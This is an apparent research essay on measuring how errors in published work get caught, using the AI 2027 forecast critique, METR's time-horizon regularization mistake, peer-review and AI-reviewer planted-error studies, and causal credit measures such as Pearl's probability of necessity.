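Lifland and Jurkovic date the update to their model to 7 May 2025 and say that it responded to feedback. According to titotal, it reached the public website only on 8 June, without an announcement. By then, titotal had written most of the critique. Lifland apologised for the quiet update and said the team had been planning to announce it. Anyone who read the forecast in May and came back in late June would have found later dates, and might not have known why.

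Smaller changes left even less trace. One of the AI 2027 graphs placed an AI model at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and the website showed the corrected version from July. The writer Scott Alexander, who had helped with the scenario, posted a graph of 50% time horizons mislabeled as 80%, and fixed it when titotal told him. These fixes are easy to find now only because titotal mentioned the mistakes in a widely read critique.

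The authors were more open afterwards, and marked their significant later edits to the write-up. In their first reply to titotal, they wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but they later struck this out and added that it plausibly would. They also volunteered another bug in the disputed graph, which they had found months after the critique. Each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to get 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to doublings of its logarithm. titotal had not found this bug despite spending weeks questioning the team about the graph.

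René Aquarius and colleagues found that journals also make silent edits, collecting 131 articles published between 2005 and 2024 that publishers had changed without issuing a notice. The cases came largely from readers who happened to notice a change, so the figure is a minimum and is little help in estimating how common silent edits are. For forum posts, someone could measure the rate by saving a random sample on the day they appear, saving the same posts again a year later, and checking which changes the authors had marked. When a commenter prompted a silent edit, public review looks less effective than it is, because the record doesn't show that it caught the error.

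### Would a journal have caught the faults?

The economist Tyler Cowen had argued for years that people who warn of disaster from AI should submit their work to traditional peer review, and he took titotal's critique as vindication. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom the project thanks among its draft reviewers, called this absurd. He considered the critique itself to be peer review, since the authors had published their reasoning and code, a capable stranger had examined them in detail, and the authors had improved the model. He thought traditional peer review was completely broken by comparison.

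A commenter on Mowshowitz's article defended journals. Before AI 2027 came out, an editor independent of the authors would have chosen anonymous referees and decided whether the authors had answered their objections. The commenter argued that most readers had neither the time nor the expertise to check the forecast's methods, and would probably never see the critique. They would see many pages of supporting research and assume the authors knew what they were doing. The commenter added that journal review doesn't prevent public criticism later, so there is no need to choose between them.

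The case partly supports each side. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, well before the critique appeared, so a large audience saw the uncorrected forecast. titotal at first planned to ignore AI 2027, and examined the code only because the scenario kept spreading, helped by a YouTube video with millions of views. Public review of this kind therefore depends on a work becoming famous, as it did with the Botvinick post. An editor would have sent the model to referees whether or not it was famous, and would have asked them about its structure, which almost nobody had done.

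On the other hand, the public process took about two months, which is quick compared with most journals. I also doubt that referees would have found the bug. The original write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal had to work out the formulas from the code, and referees often don't run an author's code. A good referee would probably have asked for the equations and a justification of the superexponential curve, and might have asked how well the model fitted past data. That last request would have exposed the bug only if the authors had then done the test. My guess would be too generous to journals if it assumed an ideal referee, and one case can't show what a typical referee would have done.

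### Measuring what usually stays hidden

A few journals have counted the errors they remove before publication. The *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* required authors to hand over their data and code, and had an assistant run the code before a paper appeared. Nicholas Eubank, who did these checks, reported on the 24 empirical papers checked from September 2012 onwards. Only four of the 24 packages of data and code needed no changes. Thirteen contained code that would not run without errors, and eight lacked the code for some of the results in the paper. In 14 papers, or 58%, the results differed from those the authors' own code produced.

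Some of the differences were rounding errors. Others were regression coefficients with the wrong sign or label, or badly mistaken counts of observations. The authors corrected them before publication, so none needed a correction notice. A reader of the journal's published corrections would not learn that more than half of these papers had arrived with results their own code did not support. With only 24 papers, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%.

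These figures count the errors found per paper. They don't give a catch rate, because Eubank did not know how many errors the check had missed. The check compares a paper with its own code, so it would have missed the faulty formula in the AI 2027 model, because the code implemented that formula as written. But it would probably have flagged the graph that did not come from the model and the fitted curve that the simulation never used.

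Preprints also show what changes before formal publication, because the public can compare the first posted version with the journal version. Liam Brierley and colleagues used automated comparison and manual reading to study biomedical preprints that were posted and then published in journals by the end of April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the papers about Covid-19 and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes did not alter the paper's overall conclusion. Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues used a checklist to score how fully preprints and their published versions reported methods and results. The published versions reported about five percentage points more of the checklist items.

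Small changes don't establish that referees add little, because they have several possible explanations. The preprints may have had few errors, or the referees may have missed most of them. The corrections may have been in the methods or tables rather than the abstract. Authors also revise for their own reasons, and some changes make a paper worse. The comparison leaves out papers that a journal rejected, where referees probably catch the most serious errors, and anything that colleagues fixed before the preprint was posted. The comparison of pandemic papers also includes only those that a journal published within about four months, and papers that need heavy revision usually take longer.

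Alignment researchers could get better data on draft review without much trouble, because Google Docs keeps old versions and comments. An organisation could compare the first circulated draft of each post with the posted version and have someone independent judge which changes fixed real errors and who prompted them. Habryka would have had to search about ten versions to answer a question about AI 2027, which is tedious but possible. The team that translated theorem statements from the *Annals of Mathematics* did something similar on a small scale by disclosing how many mistakes its AI audits had found before release.

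### When scrutiny prevents errors

A check can reduce published errors without catching many, because authors who expect it may submit fewer. Suppose a journal checks papers without warning. The papers contain 100 errors in total, and the check catches 80%, leaving 20. Another journal announces the same check in advance, and its authors take more care and submit only 10 errors, of which the check catches 8 and leaves 2. Counting catches would make the announced check look a tenth as useful, even though it leaves readers with a tenth as many errors. Even if it caught only half of the 10 errors, 5 would remain, still far fewer than 20.

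The catch rate doesn't show this benefit either. It is 80% at both journals because it is a share of only the errors that were made. The marginal contribution is also a share of those errors, so it has the same limitation. Measuring deterrence requires comparing the number of errors in papers whose authors expected a check with the number in similar papers whose authors did not. Journals that began running statcheck, a program that recalculates reported statistics, have made comparisons of roughly this kind possible.

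A low number of catches does not by itself show that a check deters errors, since a useless check also catches very little. Authors who expect scrutiny still make many mistakes. The political scientists in Eubank's sample knew that someone would run their code, and 14 of the 24 still submitted results that did not match it. They might have done worse without the warning, but there was no comparison group. Expecting scrutiny also helps only if authors have time to prepare for it. The AI 2027 team published its code and offered to pay for errors, so it clearly expected people to look, but it was working up to a deadline and ran out of time to replace the simplified graph with one from the model.

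Expected scrutiny can also deter critics. Several people in Dai's discussion held back in public because a hasty comment might itself be criticized. If a forum becomes more demanding, it may have fewer visible corrections both because authors make fewer errors and because readers report fewer of the errors that remain.

### Which way the bias runs

Private fixes make draft review look less effective than it is and make public comments seem to account for a larger share of the errors caught. At Forum A, in the earlier example, draft readers removed 80 errors and commenters found 12 more. An outsider sees only those 12, which are 13% of the 92 errors caught, so draft review appears to have caught none and forum comments appear to have caught them all.

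Private fixes can also make commenters look less capable than they are, because draft readers tend to remove the easy errors first. Suppose drafts contain 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and draft readers remove 90% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones. That leaves 6 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. If commenters catch half of the remaining obvious errors and a tenth of the subtle ones, they find 3 of each, or 17% of the 36 that remain. The same commenters would have found 34 of the 100 errors in the original drafts, twice the rate. A forum whose authors share drafts widely may therefore seem to have worse commenters than one whose authors post their first attempts.

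| Question | Effect of leaving out private fixes |
|---|---|
| How well does draft review work? | Estimate too low |
| What share of all catches do public commenters make? | Estimate too high |
| How well would commenters do on unreviewed drafts? | Estimate usually too low |
| How many errors do authors make in the first place? | Estimate too low |
| How much does expected scrutiny help? | Estimate too low |

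The estimate for commenters is usually too low, but not always, because draft readers and commenters may find different errors hard. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes the bug in the AI 2027 model as fairly simple, yet hundreds of draft readers missed it because almost nobody had looked at that part of the work. Draft review of this kind can therefore leave easy errors for the public to find.

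A long list of acknowledgements can lead readers to overestimate draft review, just as hidden fixes can lead them to underestimate it. The list shows that many people received a draft, but readers may take it to mean that many people checked every part. That may have been close to the truth for the scenario in AI 2027, but it was badly wrong for the timelines model. Outsiders learned this only because someone asked about the review after a critic had found the errors.

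## Errors that nobody has found

On 3 March 2026 METR, the organisation whose data the AI 2027 forecasters used, corrected a mistake in its method for calculating time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The correction lowered this figure by up to 20% for recent models. Until someone reported it, the mistake was a latent error, meaning an error in posted work that nobody has publicly identified. Neither latent errors nor privately fixed ones appear in the correction record, but readers are still relying on the latent ones.

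### METR's time horizon model

METR estimates an AI model's horizon by having it attempt a set of tasks, now about 230, each with a measured or estimated human completion time. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

The mistake was in how the software chose the curve. Alexander Barry, who describes himself as a statistician who does some work with METR, explained it in a note that METR published on 20 March. The software should have picked the curve that best fitted the results. It instead maximised

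*C* × (fit to the results) − (steepness of the curve)²,

with *C* set to 10. Subtracting a penalty like this is called regularization, and statisticians often use it to avoid extreme conclusions from limited data. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. Flattening a curve roughly pivots it around the middle of the data. A strong model succeeds at most tasks of middling length, so its flatter curve took longer to fall to 50% and its horizon came out too long. A weak model's horizon tended to come out too short. The penalty also lowered the 80% horizons of models in general. According to METR, the fix was to raise *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

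METR doesn't say in its notes when the mistake began. It probably goes back to the March 2025 paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). If so, it stood for about a year. The paper tried regularization settings between 0.01 and 0.2, so a penalty was already part of the method. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists eleven dates between April 2025 and February 2026 on which METR added measurements of new models.

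Outsiders also cannot tell who found the mistake. The log entry for 3 March reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions only "a modelling error correction". Barry's note explains the mistake without naming a finder, who could have been a member of staff, a collaborator or a stranger reading METR's public code.

People had examined this work closely before March 2026. Kwa and colleagues had tested the faulty regularization penalty and concluded that the growth trend was not sensitive to it. But they tested its effect on the trend, not on any particular model's horizon, and the settings they reported did not include turning the penalty off. The best model in their paper had a horizon of about 110 minutes, well short of the longest tasks. The penalty distorted the estimates more as models' horizons approached the length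 of those tasks, where few data points constrain the curve.

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* publicly criticised the estimates because only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were then improving. The next month, METR (2026) released new estimates after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. METR also compared results from its old and new testing software in detail. The penalty remained after all of this.

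### Unexamined, missed and unreported errors

An error can stay hidden because nobody has checked that part of the work, because someone checked it and missed the error, or because someone noticed the error but the public never heard about it.

| State | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Never examined | Nobody checked the part that contains the error | Assigning someone to check it |
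| Examined and missed | Someone checked that part and did not see the error | A better check, or a different kind of reviewer |
| Noticed but not reported | Someone saw the error, but the public did not learn of it | Making public reports easier or more rewarding |

Much published work is probably in the first state, even when it has many readers. Gøtzsche (2009), in *Readers as research detectives*, writes that people who use medical research read far more conclusions than abstracts, and far more abstracts than full papers. He adds that many inconsistencies are found only when someone repeatedly cross-checks every small detail. The structure of the AI 2027 timelines model was effectively in the first state before publication. METR's penalty was in the second state, at least in that its own researchers had tested the setting.

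Hubinger's objection to the Botvinick post went unreported until Shah commented. Sometimes a critic tries to report an error and an editor rejects the report. *COMPare*, a project that identified 58 clinical trials with misreported outcomes, sent correction letters to the journals. Editors rejected most of the initial letters, although all of these trials had breached the guidelines on reporting outcomes. Errors that are found but not publicly reported still count as catches, so a channel's true catch rate can be higher than its public record suggests.

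The distinction between unexamined and missed errors is useful for deciding what to fix. In the correction formula, the share of errors found publicly, *f*, is the product of two other shares:

*f* = share of errors in parts that someone checks × share of those errors that the checkers spot.

In the earlier example, commenters at Forum B found 3.3% of the posted errors. They might have checked a thirtieth of the work and found every error in it, or checked all of it and found one error in thirty. In the first case, the forum needs more readers. In the second, more readers of the same kind might add very little, and the forum needs people with other skills or a different method of checking.

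### Why recent work looks cleaner

Even an error that someone will eventually report can stay latent for years. Suppose that readers find 10% of the remaining errors each year. After *t* years they will have found

1 − 0.9^*t*

of the original errors. That is 10% after one year, 41% after five and 65% after ten. It takes more than six and a half years to find half of them.

Now suppose a forum's authors post 100 errors every year. After five years, the oldest batch will have 41 corrections, while the batch posted a year ago will have 10. A reader comparing the two might conclude that the forum's work had become four times as reliable, even though it had not changed. Anyone who judged METR's horizon work by its public corrections in February 2026 would have missed the penalty for the same reason.

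One remedy is to compare papers at the same age, for instance by counting only corrections that appear within two years of posting. This works if readers search equally hard in every period, but they may not, especially now that AI checkers can examine thousands of old papers in a few days. A burst of corrections to work from 2021 could result from a new checking tool rather than an unusually high number of errors that year.

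A constant 10% chance of discovery each year is also optimistic, because readers tend to find the easy errors early and then lose interest. The table compares it with a case in which half of the errors are easy, with a 19% chance each year, and half are hard, with a 1% chance.

| Years since posting | Found if every error has a 10% yearly chance | Found if half have a 19% chance and half have a 1% chance |
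|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 49% |
| 20 | 88% | 58% |

The two cases look the same after a year and quite similar after five. After 20 years, readers have found almost all the easy errors but only 18% of the hard ones.

Some errors may never be found. Suppose one body of work has 100 errors, each with a 10% yearly chance of discovery, and another has 200, of which 100 have the same chance and 100 have none. On average, both would produce 10 corrections in the first year, 9 in the second and about 8 in the third, and they would keep matching in every later year. Readers would eventually find every error in the first but only half of those in the second. Since nobody could tell the two apart from their correction counts, the missed errors have to be measured another way.

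### Planting errors

The correction record doesn't show how many errors exist in total, so researchers who want to measure a catch rate can plant a known number themselves. If they plant 20 errors in a text and a reviewer finds five, the reviewer's catch rate for planted errors is 25%.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer during the study.

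| Paper | Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

The average reviewer missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and training had only a slight effect. Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers overall were particularly weak at spotting errors concerning the study's context.

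These rates may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the researchers tested the first paper on three editors and two postgraduate students and dropped the errors that none of them found. On the other hand, a referee who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop looking. Finding three errors out of nine can be enough for a sound decision, but it leaves six for the author to find and fix if the paper goes ahead.

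Researchers can now run similar tests on AI reviewers much more cheaply. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They used an AI model to make three altered copies of each paper. Each copy normally had four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one more general error, such as a mismatch between the methods and the results. The errors had three levels of severity. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might make the units of an equation impossible.

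The study tested twelve reviewing systems, including Skepthical, which the researchers built. Skepthical found the most errors in the astrophysics papers, at 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in the machine learning papers, at 81.1%. Detection rates depended heavily on the type of error.

| Type of error | Best rate in astrophysics | Best rate in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
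| Numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General | 82% | 84% |
| Citations | 47% | 60% |

No single system achieved all of these rates. On average across the four types, almost every system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

The choice of AI model made the largest difference. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models that other researchers had built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. AI review therefore has no single catch rate, and a journal that adopts an AI checker needs results for the exact system it will use.

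The researchers also ran the systems on unaltered copies to measure false alarms. These papers can contain real errors, so AI judges and automated calculations assessed whether the flags were correct. The false-positive rate was below 10% for most systems, and flags about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. AI judges also decided whether each review had found the planted errors. The judges agreed with one another most of the time, but the researchers checked them against a human on only one paper.

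Other planted errors have been much harder for AI models to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models to insert errors that undermine a key claim in a paper, and filtered out trivial edits. Their benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs, drawn from papers that a leading machine learning conference accepted in 2025. Each model they tested had to rank the passages most likely to contain the error. The best model, GPT-5, had the right passage among its first three choices 19.2% of the time, and among its first ten 39.1% of the time. A person who read all ten passages would therefore not see the error in most cases.

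### Auditing published papers

Planted errors can measure how well a reviewer does, but estimating how many errors published papers contain requires examining the papers afresh. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 model looked for errors with a clear right answer, such as bad formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and another tried to remove the false alarms. The instructions excluded matters of judgement such as experimental design.

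The checker flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper, and only 19 of the 2,500 papers had no flags at all. To convert flags into errors, one needs the checker's precision and its recall, or catch rate. The researchers examined 316 flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors and found that the checker caught 60% of them. The number of errors per paper is then

flags × precision ÷ recall = 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

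On these figures, the checker found about 3.9 real errors in a typical paper and missed 2.6. All of these papers had passed peer review, but the figures don't show what share of errors the referees caught, because nobody knows how many they had removed.

The estimate of 6.5 is rough. All 90 planted errors came from altered copies of five papers, each written or co-written by at least one member of the research team. Because of sampling error alone, the true recall could easily be between 50% and 70%, which would give between 5.5 and 7.8 errors per paper, and relying on so few papers makes the real uncertainty larger. If the checker did no better on natural errors than GPT-5 did in FLAWS, the estimate would be about 10 errors per paper. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different methods and kinds of error, but it shows how much the estimate depends on recall.

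The precision figure also came from an unrepresentative sample. The researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive error and checked the flags themselves. Precision might be higher or lower in ordinary papers.

Most of the errors were minor. Human checkers classed 86 of the 263 confirmed errors, about a third, as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The rest were errors such as wrong cross-references and typos in formulas that did not affect the main results. The share of potentially substantive errors is probably lower in papers at large, because the sampled papers were chosen for having at least one error flagged as such. Most papers could therefore have sound conclusions even if they average an estimated 6.5 errors each. Still, the checker flagged at least one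 potentially substantive error in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

An audit avoids the problem of delay because it applies the same check to old and new papers at the same time. The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, whereas a count of public corrections would tend to make the newer papers look better. The number also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper, so appendices, which NeurIPS required in the same file only in the later years, could explain only part of the rise. This is reasonable evidence that newer papers contain more errors of these kinds, unless the checker is better at reading newer papers.

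The exclusions are a serious limitation for alignment research. The Botvinick post would probably have passed this audit, because its problem was that its conclusion went beyond the evidence. An audit of forum posts would need people to judge whether each conclusion follows from its evidence, and they would sometimes disagree.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

A common objection to these measurements is that planted errors differ from the ones authors make. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of errors may not match the natural one. This could make the tests too easy. If someone changes a sign in the middle of a correct derivation, the later lines still follow from the original sign, so a careful reader can spot the mismatch. When an author makes the same mistake, the wrong sign usually carries through to the end, so the later lines are consistent with it. Planted errors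 can also be too hard to find, for instance if they are tiny changes that no referee would bother to check.

Using real errors instead has its own problems. Xi and colleagues point out that when authors withdraw a preprint, they often don't explain exactly what the mistake was, and that public critics sometimes misunderstand a paper. Any collection of known errors also leaves out errors that nobody has found.

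A few studies have nevertheless measured how well people find natural errors. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to search the tables and figures of a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. In one table, for example, a measurement went from 1,546 to 1,539, but the report gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Another table listed 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people.

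The research team knew of 37 discrepancies beforehand, and the readers found two more. With 39 discrepancies and 260 readers, there were 10,140 chances to spot one, and readers did so 474 times, a catch rate of 4.7%. Of the readers, 62% found none, while the most successful found 26. Some 82% missed the most noticeable discrepancy, and nobody spotted that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart failure scale.

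Professional referees might do better, since half of the participants were medical students, the typical reader spent only 20 minutes on the task, and only 30% described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Yet even the readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. The participants had also been told to look for errors, unlike people who read a paper for its results. The list of 39 included only discrepancies that someone had noticed, so the true catch rate may have been even lower. The two additions to the list came after the research team had already analysed the report at length.

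Experienced searchers can do much better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists separately read 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on each. They and a senior colleague identified 479 discrepancies. On average, each of the three found 46% of the total, although 62% of the discrepancies were found by only one of them. The 46% figure is also too high to the extent that all four people missed other discrepancies.

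The average *BMJ* reviewer caught about 30% of planted errors, which is between the catch rates for natural errors in these two studies. Low catch rates are therefore not just a product of planting unnatural errors. But this doesn't prove that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, because the readers, papers and types of error were all different. Seeded tests are more reliable for comparing channels. If one channel finds twice as many planted errors as another in the same papers, it is probably better at finding real errors of a similar kind, even if both rates would be different outside the test.

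The harder problem is that researchers can plant only the kinds of error they think of. METR's penalty was a standard technique with an unsuitable setting, and the sensitivity test in the original paper had made it look harmless. A reviewer's score on planted sign errors and wrong citations would be weak evidence of whether they would find a fault like that. Seeded tests for alignment research should therefore include such faults, along with conclusions that go beyond their evidence.

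### Do important errors surface anyway?

Some people accept that many errors stay undetected but doubt that this matters much. They argue that if a result is important, others will build on it and eventually notice that something is wrong, so the errors that survive are mostly in work that nobody uses.

METR's estimates give this argument some support. Many people relied on them, and someone did find the mistake after about a year. Barry then tested a range of other assumptions in the model, since one mistake raised the possibility of others. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Obscure work would probably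 not have received this much attention.

But people can use a number for a long time without testing it. The AI 2027 forecasters took their starting point, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, from METR's data. The penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, so this figure was probably a little too short. Even titotal's long critique of the forecast did not identify the penalty.

Building on a result exposes an error when the error makes something fail visibly. A bug in a widely used program may crash other programs, and a false lemma may lead to a contradiction. An estimate that is 20% too high does neither, particularly when the margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction, as it is for METR's horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which revises a forecast after METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, warns against taking the exact figure literally.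 That caution limits the harm a moderate error can do, but it also makes the error harder to notice, because readers expect the figures to be somewhat off. Many claims in alignment research are about AI systems that do not exist yet, and errors in those claims may be even harder to notice.

The argument is weakest for results that discourage further work. If a paper wrongly concludes that a safety technique fails, other researchers may drop the technique, and then nobody does the follow-up work that would expose the mistake. Such an error could matter a lot and still attract less scrutiny than a false claim of success. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to audit a random sample of negative results, including ones that nobody has cited for years.

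## Who deserves credit when several channels find the same flaw

Someone found the mistake in METR's time horizons after about a year. If that person had missed it, another reader might have reported it the following week, or the faulty figures might have stood for several more years. The finder contributed much more in the second case, but the public correction would look the same in both. Correction records usually credit whoever reported an error first, which tends to exaggerate how much the correction depended on that person.

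### Five measures of credit

Suppose a commenter points out a wrong formula soon after a post appears. Eight months later, a replication team that has not read the comments finds the same error. There are at least five ways to measure how much credit the comments deserve.

| Measure | Question it answers | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| First public report | Which channel reported the error first? | Comments |
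| Any independent find | Did comments find the error without help from another channel? | Yes |
| Sole catch | Were comments the only channel to find it? | No |
| Marginal contribution | How much larger is the share of errors caught with comments than without them? | No larger, over a year |
| Lead time | How much earlier did comments find the error than the next channel would have? | Eight months |

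The marginal contribution depends on the period measured. Over six months it would be one error, because the replication team had not reached the formula by then.

If the team had read the comment first, it would probably have skipped the formula. Comments would then look like the only channel to find the error, although their marginal contribution over a year would still be zero. So even when the public record shows that only one channel caught an error, others may have caught it without that channel.

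### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Philosophers tend to illustrate this problem with assassins. Many start from the idea, developed by David Lewis in 1973, that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), assassins A and B both aim at a dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't fire, and A's shot kills the dictator. A clearly caused the death, yet the dictator would have died without A, because B would have fired. This is pre-emption, in which one process produces an effect and stops another that would have produced it. In overdetermination, both assassins fire, both bullets hit at once, and either would have been enough to kill the dictator.

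Lewis dealt with pre-emption by tracing a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has already decided not to shoot, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A. Forum comments can work the same way. Once a comment is up, a second reader who had noticed the same error doesn't write another. From then on, the correction depends on the first comment, which depends on the person who wrote it. So that person caused the correction, even though it would have happened without them.

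This method doesn't help with overdetermination. If two readers post the same objection within a minute of each other, the correction depends on neither. Lewis thought such cases make a poor test of a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other philosophers treat them as counterexamples to the idea that an effect must depend on its cause. He finds none of the attempts to deal with pre-emption and overdetermination entirely satisfactory.

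People who run a forum don't need to settle this debate. They can decide whom to thank for a correction by looking at what actually caused it, but to decide whether to keep a channel, they need to know what would have happened without it.

### Three channels and 100 errors

Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors. Within a year, commenters find any given error with probability 0.6, a replication team with probability 0.5, and the author, on rechecking the work, with probability 0.3. The channels are independent, so whether one finds an error makes no difference to whether another does. The share that at least one of them finds is

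1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.86.

Without comments it is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65.

Comments therefore catch 21 errors in 100 that would otherwise be missed. But if commenters are always first when several channels find the same error, they will get credit in the public record for 60 of the 86 errors caught, or 70%.

| Measure | Comments | Replication | Author's recheck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
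| First report, if comments come first and the recheck last | 60 | 20 | 6 | 86 |
| First report, if the recheck comes first and comments last | 21 | 35 | 30 | 86 |
| Any independent find | 60 | 50 | 30 | 140 |
| Sole catch | 21 | 14 | 6 | 41 |
| Marginal contribution | 21 | 14 | 6 | 41 |

Credit for first reports depends heavily on speed. If commenters become slow and authors become quick, first reports from comments drop from 60 to 21, even though commenters find errors just as well as before. A channel's sole catches equal its marginal contribution here only because no channel's work affects another's. The table leaves out lead time, which takes dates as well as probabilities to calculate.

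The estimate of 21 lost errors also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the other two channels together found everything that commenters find, removing comments would lose nothing. If the author found only errors that replication also finds, and replication overlapped with comments as little as possible, removing comments would lose 50 errors. The three catch rates are the same in both cases, so working out what a channel adds also requires knowing how far its catches overlap with the others'. In practice, an error that is subtle for one reader is often subtle for the next, so the true loss would probably be below 21.

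### The probability of necessity

Marginal contribution is an average over many errors. To ask whether a particular find depended on a channel, one needs a different quantity. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defined the probability of necessity as the chance that an effect would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(*Y* would not have happened without *X* | *X* and *Y* both happened).

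Let *X* mean that a post is open to comments, and *Y* that someone finds a given error in it within a year. In the example, 86 errors are found, and 21 of them would not have been found without comments, so PN is 21/86, or 24%. For the 60 errors that commenters find, the chance that comments were necessary is 21/60, or 35%.

Pearl also defined a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the cause would produce the effect in cases where neither is present. Without comments, 35 errors go unfound. Opening the posts to comments would expose 21 of them, so the probability of sufficiency is 60%, the same as the commenters' catch rate. If an AI checker that independently finds half of all errors is added, the probability of sufficiency stays at 60%, but PN falls from 24% to 11%. Commenters are still as good at finding errors, but they matter less because the AI checker would find many of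 the same ones.

Nobody can observe PN directly, because a given post is either open to comments or closed. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what different kinds of data can establish. Suppose a forum opens some posts to comments at random, and people find 86% of the errors in the open posts and 65% in the closed ones. If opening a post never prevents a find, then

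PN = (0.86 − 0.65) / 0.86 = 24%.

Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Without it, even a perfect experiment gives only a range:

(0.86 − 0.65) / 0.86 ≤ PN ≤ 0.35 / 0.86,

or from 24% to 41%. PN would be at the top of the range if comments exposed all 35 errors that people would otherwise miss, but also caused people to miss 14 that they would otherwise have found. Comments could have such an effect, because a replication team might skip a post whose comment thread is full of praise.

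Courts have often held a defendant responsible for an injury if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, if nothing else distorts the comparison, PN is above 50% in such cases, which means the exposure more likely than not caused the injury. Comments raise the chance of finding an error by a factor of only 1.3, and PN is below 50% even at the top of the range. By that standard, nobody could say that a typical find probably depended on comments.

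Most forums have run no such experiment, and have only their records. Suppose a record covers 200 errors, half in posts that received comments and half in posts that did not. People found 86 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Putting these rates into the same formula gives

(0.86 − 0.40) / 0.86 = 53%.

This would be a mistake if popular posts attract both comments and replications, because people would have found many of the 86 errors without the comments. Suppose an experiment showed that with comments closed everywhere, people would have found 105 of the 200 errors instead of 126, a difference of 21. Assuming monotonicity, PN for the 86 errors is 21/86, which is again 24% and less than half of the naive figure.

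Without the experiment, Tian and Pearl's results allow PN to be anything from 0 to 100%. The record limits a related quantity, the share of all errors that people would find with comments and miss without them. It can't exceed the share found in posts with comments plus the share missed in posts without them (43% + 30% = 73%). Its lower limit is zero, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes as vacuous.

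These formulas count only whether someone finds an error within a fixed period. Pearl mentions that epidemiologists have a separate measure that accounts for when an effect occurs, which is closer to lead time. One could also grade the outcome as found within a month, found within a year, or not found. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends PN to such ordered outcomes. Calculating an exact value still requires an assumption that no data can confirm, and without it one can calculate only bounds.

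### Shapley values

Marginal contributions in the example add up to 41, although the channels together catch 86 errors. A sponsor who wanted to divide a prize among the channels would need shares that add up to the whole. One well-known solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. It is the average number of new errors a channel contributes when the channels are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three channels have six possible orders.

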